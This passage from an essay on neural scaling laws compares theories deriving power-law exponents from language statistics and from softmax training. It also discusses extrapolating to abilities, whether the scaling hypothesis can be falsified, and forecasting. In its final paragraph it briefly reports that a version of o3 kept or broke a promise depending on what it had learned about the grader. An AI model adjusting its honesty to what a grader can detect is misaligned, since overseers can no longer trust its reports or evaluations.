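Why error falls as a power law is still unknown, according to Simon and colleagues, although theorists can now calculate the exponent in some cases. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the text itself. Words far apart are less closely related than words close together, and the strength of the relationship falls with distance n roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any relationship weaker than about P^(−1/2). A model trained on that sample can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance n*, where the two are equal:

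n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Extra context also makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). Putting n* into that expression gives the error that more text could remove:

reducible error ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on each collection, and the learning curves agreed with these figures.

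This is a real prediction, because they didn't adjust the exponent to fit the learning curves. But it depends partly on neural networks, since they estimated γ from the errors of trained models. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks. They tested it only where the useful context was a few tens of tokens long, while the leading models can take in more than 100,000.

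Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive power laws from the network instead. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, which the softmax function turns into a probability. To become nearly certain of one token, the model has to push that token's score far above the others, but the training signal weakens as the model nears certainty. Liu and Gore argue that this makes error fall as the inverse cube root of training time, and so roughly of the amount of text, whatever the text is like.

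They also get an exponent of 1/3 for model size. In their account, one part of the error halves when the network's width doubles, and another halves when its depth doubles. Doubling both width and depth therefore halves both parts of the error. This takes about eight times as many parameters, so the exponent is 1/3, because 8^(−1/3) = 1/2.

Halving the reducible error would take about 8 times as much text according to Liu and Gore's theory, but about 42 times as much for TinyStories and nearly 140 times for Wikipedia according to Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs give an exponent of 0.28 or 0.37, depending on who fits them, so large models seem closer to Liu and Gore's 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with the text determining the exponent early in training and softmax determining it later, when the model is more confident.

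That would reconcile the two sides, but the details of both are unsettled. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also finds exponents near 1/3 in language models, but traces them to the parts of the network that determine which earlier words to use, rather than to the final choice of word. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive power laws from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. Their formula closely matches experiments on real text, but their model predicts each word from only the one before it.

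Two theories that explain the same curve can disagree about whether progress will plateau when developers run short of new text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, progress depends on the amount of text because a model needs more of it to detect weaker relationships. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps matters more, so reusing good and varied text might keep the error falling.

### From error to abilities

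Even a perfect theory of the error curve would leave out the abilities people care about, because the error is an average over all kinds of text and an important skill may hardly affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic cuts the error on those tokens by 2 units. The average error then falls by only 0.0002, about a thousandth of the reducible error of a model like Chinchilla, which is too small to notice on the curve.

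Comparing models with people is just as awkward. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) points out that GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, seemed better than people at predicting the next token but was far worse at real tasks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks changed as error fell. Scores improved smoothly enough to predict on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which trained similar models and set up the test differently. Some of the irregular results may therefore reflect poor measurement more than how networks learn.

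Models with the same error tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, provided they learned from the same text. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their small-scale experiments, but stress that it is often impossible to know in advance what those abilities will be. The requirement that models learn from the same text is also restrictive, because companies change their training text all the time.

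Connecting these abilities to general intelligence still requires choosing which tasks count, deciding how to weigh them, and explaining why abilities improve together. After models learn to predict text, companies also train them by reinforcement learning, which the curves for next-word error don't cover. Simon and colleagues compare their own theory, learning mechanics, to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and place learning mechanics furthest from psychology.

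### Whether the scaling hypothesis can be wrong

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is only about the error curve and is easy to test. The strong version is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong version as it now stands, because if an ability fails to appear, a supporter can always say that it requires a bigger model or that a different ability will appear instead.

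Part of the unpredictability may come from the choice of measure. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time passes about 0.1% of the time, one at 80% passes 11%, and one at 95% passes 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but someone tracking accuracy per digit could have predicted it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their predictions and measures before an experiment. They also want a reason to think that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in an animal. Apes live by cooperating and competing, so it makes sense that they would track what others know, and tests of this ability agree with one another. No similar account exists of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that models may be intelligent anyway, because a property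 can exist before anyone can measure it, as heat did before thermometers.

Their main argument is sound, but it applies only to the vague form of the hypothesis. Anyone can make the hypothesis testable by naming an ability, a test and a date. Some researchers did this when they forecast that AI would match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. Such forecasts extrapolate from scores on existing tests. Predicting an ability that no current model shows is much harder, and the error curve gives little help.

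### Forecasting without a mechanism

Many people think a reliable trend is enough, even without a theory to explain it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* treats intelligence as largely solved, as the result of using enough computing power to search for programs that predict well. The essay admits that this doesn't explain why g is so general, but takes the smoothness of scaling laws as evidence that present methods aren't badly flawed. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler described planetary orbits, and Boyle the behaviour of gases, before anyone could explain them.

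Boyle's law also shows the risk. It states that doubling the pressure on a gas at constant temperature halves its volume. Steam at 100 °C roughly obeys the law until it reaches ordinary atmospheric pressure, then condenses into water and shrinks about 1,600-fold. Boyle's law can't predict this from measurements at low pressure, because it doesn't account for what holds a liquid together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats an AI scaling law as a local description, not a universal theorem, because its slope can differ between kinds of experiment.

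Extrapolation has worked best for next-word error within one training method. Researchers have followed the same kind of curve over many orders of magnitude. Chinchilla also beat a model four times its size, as Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis implied it would. Even here, small mistakes can have large consequences. Kaplan and colleagues' curves, for example, led developers to build oversized models.

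Training models to reason at length seems to have changed the trend in capability. A forecaster in early 2024 who extended the trend for non-reasoning models, about 6 ECI points a year from GPT-4 onwards, would have predicted a score of about 141 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, which put it about eight months ahead of that forecast at the new rate of progress. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, but the forecaster could not have worked out from the old trend when it would end or how steep the next one would be.

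If researchers find a new method every few years, a long enough trend will include the average effect of these methods. This is a good reason to use trends for forecasts over a few years, and the highest score has kept rising at a steady rate since reasoning models arrived. The argument is weaker for distant forecasts, because AI has had only one or two such changes in the period that the index covers. It also doesn't help with questions about size alone, since the scores reflect size along with everything else that developers improve.

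A new method could also look bad for most of its development. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks in large, unstable steps on small, varied datasets. It predicts that they would perform poorly until near the end and then generalise much as people do. The essay calls this idea unlikely, but if something like it worked, researchers who judged it by its early results would abandon it, and it would never appear in the trend.

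### What a theory would have to predict

A theory of minimum network size would take a task and a body of training text and predict the number of parameters below which a network must fail, however well people train it. Wang and colleagues' figure of about 124 parameters per bit is a first step, but they fitted it to experiments with knowledge graphs rather than deriving it. A full theory would predict the minimum for a task such as a ten-step proof in ordinary language, and how much smaller that minimum would be if the model could write down its steps.

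A theory that predicts a peak in performance would have to give the size at which performance starts to fall even with plenty of data and well-chosen settings. It would also have to identify what the larger network does worse and explain why better training can't fix it. Since brains and chips have different delays and energy needs, the theory should predict different peaks for them, for reasons that engineers and biologists can measure. Evidence could also count against a theory that predicts no peak, if a smaller network kept beating larger ones after every reasonable attempt to improve the larger ones.

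For linked abilities, the theory would have to predict how much training in one skill improves another that the developer hasn't trained. It should predict this in both directions, since the benefit can be much larger one way than the other. Researchers could do this by finding the processes inside a network that both skills use and predicting how damaging one of those processes would affect each skill. In a contingent world, damaging the processes behind one skill would leave most others intact.

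Honesty needs a different prediction because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. If intelligence itself makes models honest, equally capable models should be about equally honest, even if their developers rewarded different things. Yet the late version of o3 mostly kept or mostly broke its promise, depending on what it had learned about the grader. A theory that links honesty to intelligence would have to explain how one model could do both.
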